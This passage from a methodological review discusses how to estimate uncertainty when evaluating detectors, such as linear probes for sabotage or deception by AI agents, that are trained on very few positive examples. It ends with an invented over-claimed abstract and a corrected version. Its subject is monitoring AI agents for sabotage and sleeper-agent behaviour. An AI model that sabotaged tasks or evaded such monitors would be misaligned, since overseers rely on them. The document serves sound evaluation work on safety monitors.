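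For the test set, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends standard errors that account for related questions, paired comparisons between models, and calculating the necessary test size beforehand. On a reading-comprehension benchmark with many questions per passage, accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error. In the paper's worked example, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of three percentage points requires about 969 independent questions. The paper treats the model as fixed and the questions as random, which suits a claim about one detector but leaves out the variation from retraining on different examples. Its formulas also apply to averages over many questions, so AUROC or a perfect score on ten positives requires different ones.

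The closest research to few-example detectors is on text classification. In *FLEX*, Bragg, Cohan and colleagues (2021) simulated how to divide a fixed amount of computing between training draws and test items. They needed more than 60 draws before their 95% intervals contained the true accuracy between 94% and 96% of the time. Several earlier studies had used one, five or ten. Their benchmark uses 90 draws per dataset, each with one to five training examples per class and about 470 test items on average. It provides no extra labelled data for tuning on the test tasks, and it gives every method the same draws so that researchers can make paired comparisons. Each draw took their model about a minute and a half of processor time. Fitting a linear probe to stored activations is usually much faster, so computing time is not a good reason to use a single draw.

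Bragg and colleagues could draw 90 handfuls of training examples because they started with large labelled datasets, which a team looking for sabotage lacks. They also measured accuracy on test sets with equal numbers from each class, and took each handful and its test items from the same dataset. A detector could do very well on these tests and still have poor recall at a low false positive rate, or fail on a new kind of deception.

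*REFORMS* (*Science Advances*, 2024) is a 32-item checklist for research that uses machine learning to support scientific claims. Its items cover the number of cases in each class, duplicates across training and test data, suitable baselines, sources of uncertainty, and contexts where researchers don't expect their findings to hold. Its guidelines mention uncertainty from training data, test data and the training process, but don't set a number of draws or include recall at a low false positive rate.

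The checklist also excludes much of the work on safety detectors. Kapoor and colleagues leave out research on machine-learning methods, although they say parts of the checklist could help there. They also leave out everyday commercial prediction, partly because companies can often see whether their predictions come true. That reason doesn't hold for a deception monitor, because a company may never learn about the lies the monitor missed. A developer who uses such a monitor therefore needs the checklist more than most commercial users do.

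*Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) examines how many training runs it takes to show that two methods perform equally well within a chosen margin. In one earlier comparison, with two runs per method, the average AUROCs were within 0.006 of each other. Given the variation between runs, two runs per method would have established equivalence within 0.01 only about 3% of the time, even if the methods were identical. An 80% chance of establishing it would take about 12 runs per method.

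That figure assumes a standard deviation between runs of 0.008, which is small for a few-example detector. When BERT, an older language model, learned a task with a standard deviation of 0.061 between runs, the same formula required 636 runs per method for a margin of one accuracy point and 27 for a margin of five. With the formula's σ(draw) of 0.06, a few-example recipe would need about as many runs, so it will rarely be practical to show that two recipes are equally good within 0.01.

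Knopov and Shvai recommend a pilot of four to six runs per method to estimate the variation, and advise against relying on their formula for fewer than five runs. When they tried the procedure on 1,000 small image networks, about two-thirds of the pilots underestimated the number of runs needed. The final experiments established equivalence 60 to 66% of the time instead of the planned 80%. Using a cautious upper estimate of the variance raised this to 78 to 80%, but required about 50% more runs. Pilots can also miss rare, very bad results, since ten runs have a 60% chance of including none of the worst 5%.

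In Knopov and Shvai's model, runs differ only in their random seed. A researcher can adapt the method to few-example detectors by giving each run a fresh set of training examples, so that the measured variation includes the effect of which examples were drawn. More runs on one test set still can't show how a method would do on another. Knopov and Shvai say that this requires several benchmarks or an explicit model of how benchmarks arise.

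| Guidance | Variation between training draws | Test-set error | Recall at low false positive rates | Data unlike the training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice in privacy research | no | no | yes | no |
| *Adding Error Bars to Evals* | no | yes | no | no |
| Bragg and colleagues | yes | yes | no | no |
| Kapoor and colleagues | mentioned, without a number | yes | no | yes |
| Knopov and Shvai | only if each run uses new examples | yes | no | mentioned as a limit |

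### When there are no positives to spare

A team with ten real positives may object that it needs all of them for training. In the Gaussian model from earlier sections, with δ = 4, 100 dimensions and plenty of negatives, training on five positives instead of ten lowers the expected AUROC only from 0.987 to 0.970. However, testing on the other five gives only a rough estimate of recall. Even if the detector catches all five, the 95% interval for its recall starts at 48%.

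A team with ten real positives can sometimes save all of them for testing by training the probe on invented contrast pairs, like Anthropic's questions for the sleeper agents. This is a strong reason to try such a probe first, even if the team later trains on real cases.

Rotation is cross-validation with one positive held out at a time, so every positive is used for both training and testing. With ten positives, this produces ten detectors, each tested on the positive it wasn't trained on. Their raw scores are not on a common scale, so the team should set each detector's threshold on separate negatives and count how many positives are caught. Catching all ten would give an interval of roughly 69 to 100% for recall. As usual with cross-validation, the interval is only approximate, and the team will deploy a different detector, trained on all ten positives.

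Rotation is less informative if the positives are related. Ten transcripts from three incidents allow only three fair rotations, because transcripts from the same incident have to stay together. No rotation can test the detector on a kind of misbehaviour missing from the ten transcripts.

Stand-in behaviours with plenty of labels allow more precise estimates. With 2,000 labelled examples of a stand-in, a team could make 100 separate draws of ten positives and keep 1,000 positives for testing. This would give good estimates of σ(draw) and σ(seed), and show how often a detector trained on ten positives fails badly. Tyagi and Heimersheim used spam this way, and Natarajan and colleagues used synthetic deception. *Telling FIBS* (2026) goes further by training probes on labelled falsehoods and using them to detect sabotage.

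A recipe that works on a stand-in such as spam may fail on the real target, such as sabotage, and a larger spam test will not show whether it does. Testing on several different stand-ins is better than testing on one, provided the team names them before seeing any results. Success on six out of six would be fair evidence for the recipe, but much weaker evidence for the sabotage detector the team builds with it.

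The safest option is to limit the claim to false positives, which a team can measure without any positive examples. If a detector flags 8 of 10,000 randomly chosen conversations, the 95% interval for the share it flags is about 0.03 to 0.16%. The team doesn't need to label the conversations, because any real positives among the eight would only lower the false positive rate. A developer can use the share flagged to estimate how much time reviewers would need. But a detector that never flags anything would have no false positives, so the claim means little without some evidence of recall. A team with seven known positives can support a modest claim such as "It flags fewer than two ordinary conversations in 1,000 and caught six of the seven known cases."

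### Rewriting a claim to fit its evidence

Behbahani and colleagues' waste-sorting study is a good model for work with little data. They trained each main setup with four seeds and state that their intervals cover only variation between seeds. They discovered that two of the hand images pasted into the training pictures came from test photographs, so they discarded the experiment, rebuilt the pictures and reran all four seeds. The corrected improvement was 0.034, with an interval from −0.063 to 0.199, and they conclude that the data don't support a reliable effect.

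Abstracts on safety detectors are often bolder. This one is invented:

> We show that a linear probe trained on eight sabotaged and eight ordinary coding transcripts detects sabotage with near-perfect accuracy (AUROC 0.98 ± 0.004). Monitoring AI agents for sabotage usually takes thousands of labelled examples. The probe generalises to unseen tasks and gives developers a cheap, reliable monitor for deployed agents.

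Suppose the body of the paper gives these details. One author wrote the 16 training transcripts. The researchers chose the layer using 120 other labelled transcripts. The ± 0.004 is the standard error over five seeds. A language model wrote the test set's 25 sabotaged and 25 ordinary transcripts from the same five task templates used for the training transcripts. An appendix reports that the researchers set the threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of 400 separate ordinary transcripts, and that at this threshold it caught 17 of the 25 sabotaged test transcripts. Asking the model directly whether a transcript contained sabotage gave an AUROC of 0.95.

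The detector used 136 labels, so the result does not support the claim that "eight are enough". The reported ± 0.004 omits sampling error from the test set, which is 0.020 by the Hanley–McNeil formula. Including it gives a 95% interval of 0.86 to 1.00 for the AUROC. That interval is too narrow if transcripts from the same template tend to succeed or fail together. With a correlation of 0.5, the 25 positives carry about as much information as eight independent ones, and adjusting both positives and negatives for this widens the interval to about 0.55 to 1.00.

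The "unseen tasks" are new transcripts from familiar templates, so the test doesn't show that the detector generalises. The results also don't justify calling it a "reliable monitor". If one transcript in 1,000 were sabotaged, a detector with 68% recall and a 1% false positive rate would produce about one correct flag in every 16. Fifty transcripts are also too few to establish the probe's lead of 0.03 over a direct question.

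An abstract that fits the evidence could read:

> We trained a linear probe to detect sabotage on one set of eight sabotaged and eight ordinary coding transcripts, and used 120 other labelled transcripts to choose the layer. Its AUROC was 0.98 on 25 sabotaged and 25 ordinary transcripts from the same five templates (95% interval 0.86 to 1.00, or wider if transcripts from one template are related). At a threshold set beforehand to flag 1% of ordinary transcripts, the probe caught 17 of the 25 sabotaged transcripts (68%, interval 48 to 83%). Asking the model directly gave an AUROC of 0.95. We have not tested other training sets, other kinds of sabotage or real traffic.

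The easiest way to strengthen this result would be to ask nine other people to write 16 transcripts each, without seeing the test set, then train a probe on each person's transcripts and score it on the same 50 test transcripts. This would show whether the first author's examples were typical or lucky, without requiring new positive test examples. To claim again that the probe "generalises", the researchers would need to test it on sabotage from a different source that they had not used for any earlier choice.
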